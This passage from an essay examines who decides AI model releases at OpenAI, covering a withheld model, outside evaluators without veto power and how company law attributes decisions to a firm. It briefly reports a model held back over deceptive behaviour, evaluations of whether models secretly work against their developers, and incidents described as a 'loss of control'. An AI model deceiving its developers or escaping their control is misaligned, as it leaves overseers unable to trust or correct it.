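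Jain explained the grounds for the decision, but that doesn't mean she made it. Both reports attribute it to the company. Several different sequences of events would fit OpenAI's framework and what the company has said publicly:

- The advisory group recommended against release, and the chief executive agreed.
- The chief executive designated Jain to decide, and she refused.
- The Safety and Security Committee required the company to hold the model back.
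- The people developing the model saw the test results and withdrew it before anyone had to refuse.

One person's refusal settled the matter in the first two cases, and a committee settled it in the third. In the fourth, there might have been no refusal at all. Even if only the chief executive's refusal had any formal effect, everyone who saw the tests might have shared the judgment that the model wasn't ready. Under strict joint agency, if the chief executive and the committee both refused, they blocked the model separately, however closely they agreed.

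OpenAI employees may be able to find out more, because the company says it documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning and lets employees request a summary of its recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. These records could show whether the group applied a standard it had set before the tests or made a new judgment about this model. Jain's remark about a trade-off suggests that somebody weighed the model's strengths against its faults, but that could have been one person or many.

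It isn't certain whether OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra or delayed it. The headline of Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, describes a cancellation, and reporter.gr writes that the company would concentrate on making future models safer. But in November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. That sounds more like a delay, and somebody would still have to decide when to end it.

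### Evaluators without a veto

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to examine its models and safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyze models while OpenAI trains them. Depending on what they need, evaluators can see unreleased model versions, source code and training data, and talk to the engineers responsible.

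OpenAI connects this work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and several other companies signed with President Trump in September. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. An assessor can report that those controls are inadequate without having authority to stop a release. On the terms OpenAI has described, the four organizations are therefore advisers whose approval is not required for a release.

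OpenAI can veto the publication of some of Apollo Research's findings, but Apollo has no corresponding veto over the release of the model. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo announced. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns only from talking to employees. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

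thezvi also argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In September Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. But even full access would give evaluators better evidence, not a vote. That evidence could still change the outcome. If METR found a serious flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, the chief executive or the Safety and Security Committee might refuse to go ahead, and would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't known.

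InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies across the industry demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each agreed level of capability. They leave open how this would be enforced and what part governments would play. A regulator would be a required approver if it had to accept the demonstration before a company could proceed, but a company that only had to publish its evidence could still approve its own model. OpenAI also argues that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but society has no procedure for making that decision unless governments or some other institution provide one.

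### How company law attributes a decision

If OpenAI's chief executive approves a release against the advisory group's recommendation, the release is still legally OpenAI's act. A company acts through people whom the law and its constitution authorize. Its directors run the business or oversee those who do, and they can delegate decisions to a chief executive. The law then attributes those decisions to the company, whether or not anyone else agreed.

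A board doesn't have to be unanimous either. Delaware's General Corporation Law, which covers OpenAI and many other large American companies, normally requires a majority of the directors to attend a meeting and lets a majority of those present act for the board. On a board of seven, four directors could meet and pass a resolution by three votes to one. That resolution would bind the company just as a unanimous vote of all seven would, unless the company's own rules required more votes.

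Under section 141(f) of Delaware's corporation law, directors can normally act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing or electronically. On the board of seven, any one director can therefore prevent the others from using this procedure. But if six want to release a model and the seventh won't sign, the six can hold a meeting, outvote her and approve the release.

Every director of OpenAI's nonprofit apparently agreed to the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, since Not For Private Gain calls the document that defines those powers the nonprofit board's "Unanimous Written Consent". The committee's own members don't necessarily all have to agree before they use them. A unanimous board can create a committee that decides by majority, just as the three reviewers could unanimously accept a two-of-three rule.

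English law has a similar principle for shareholders, named after the 1969 case *Re Duomatic*. The company's directors had received pay that the shareholders hadn't formally approved at a general meeting. The court held that if all the shareholders entitled to attend and vote at a meeting assent to something the meeting could have approved, their assent is as binding as a formal resolution. Shareholders with no right to vote don't have to agree, and unanimous assent can't authorize anything that a meeting couldn't.

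In both cases, unanimity replaces the formality of a meeting. A meeting lets people who disagree try to persuade the others, which matters less if nobody disagrees. But the company existed before the directors signed or the shareholders agreed, and it would still exist if they had voted four to three. If unanimity made the company an agent in law, the company would stop being one whenever its board was divided.

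People can also agree about everything without becoming a company. The three software reviewers could approve every release unanimously for ten years, but unless they legally formed a company, they would still be three people acting for their employer. Conversely, a company can have a single director who is also its only shareholder. The law treats the company as a separate person from her, although there is no group whose members could deliberate or reach a judgment together. So a company's legal identity determines who owns its assets and whom to sue, but it doesn't show that the company is a group agent in List and Pettit's sense.

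California sued OpenAI as a company over its conduct in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. To support that claim, he may need evidence of how particular people there made decisions, including who raised concerns and who dismissed them. But he doesn't have to show that they all agreed before he can hold the company to account.
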